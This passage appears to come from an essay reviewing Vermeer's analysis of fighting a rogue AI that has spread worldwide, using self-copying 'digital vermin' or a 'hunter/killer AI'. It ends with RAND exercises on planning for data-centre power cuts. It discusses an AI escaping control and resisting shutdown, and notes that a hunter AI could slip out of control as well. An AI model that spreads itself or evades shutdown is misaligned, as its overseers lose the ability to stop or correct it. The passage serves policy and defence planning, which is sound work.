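The remaining option is to fight the AI system with other software. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves onto computers everywhere and use up the processing power the rogue system needs. He also describes a "hunter/killer AI" that would find the rogue system and delete it. The vermin would take over the public's computers too, and might be impossible to remove afterwards. The hunter might need so much independence to succeed that people would lose control of it too. But it could run on whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to use whatever computers it could find. Vermeer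 thinks software is more likely to work than the other options, though he calls it highly speculative.

He concludes that existing technical tools may not be effective against an AI system that has spread worldwide, and that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis. He adds that the lack of good remedies makes prevention especially important. His reasoning is persuasive for the extreme case he considers, but it doesn't show that a smaller system would be unstoppable. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and says these would probably be better when authorities can identify specific targets.

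Local measures need preparation too. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants stressed the need for quick analysis of such an attack, infrastructure that could withstand it, and a response plan prepared beforehand. A useful plan would specify who can order a data centre to cut its power, and whom to call if it is in another country.
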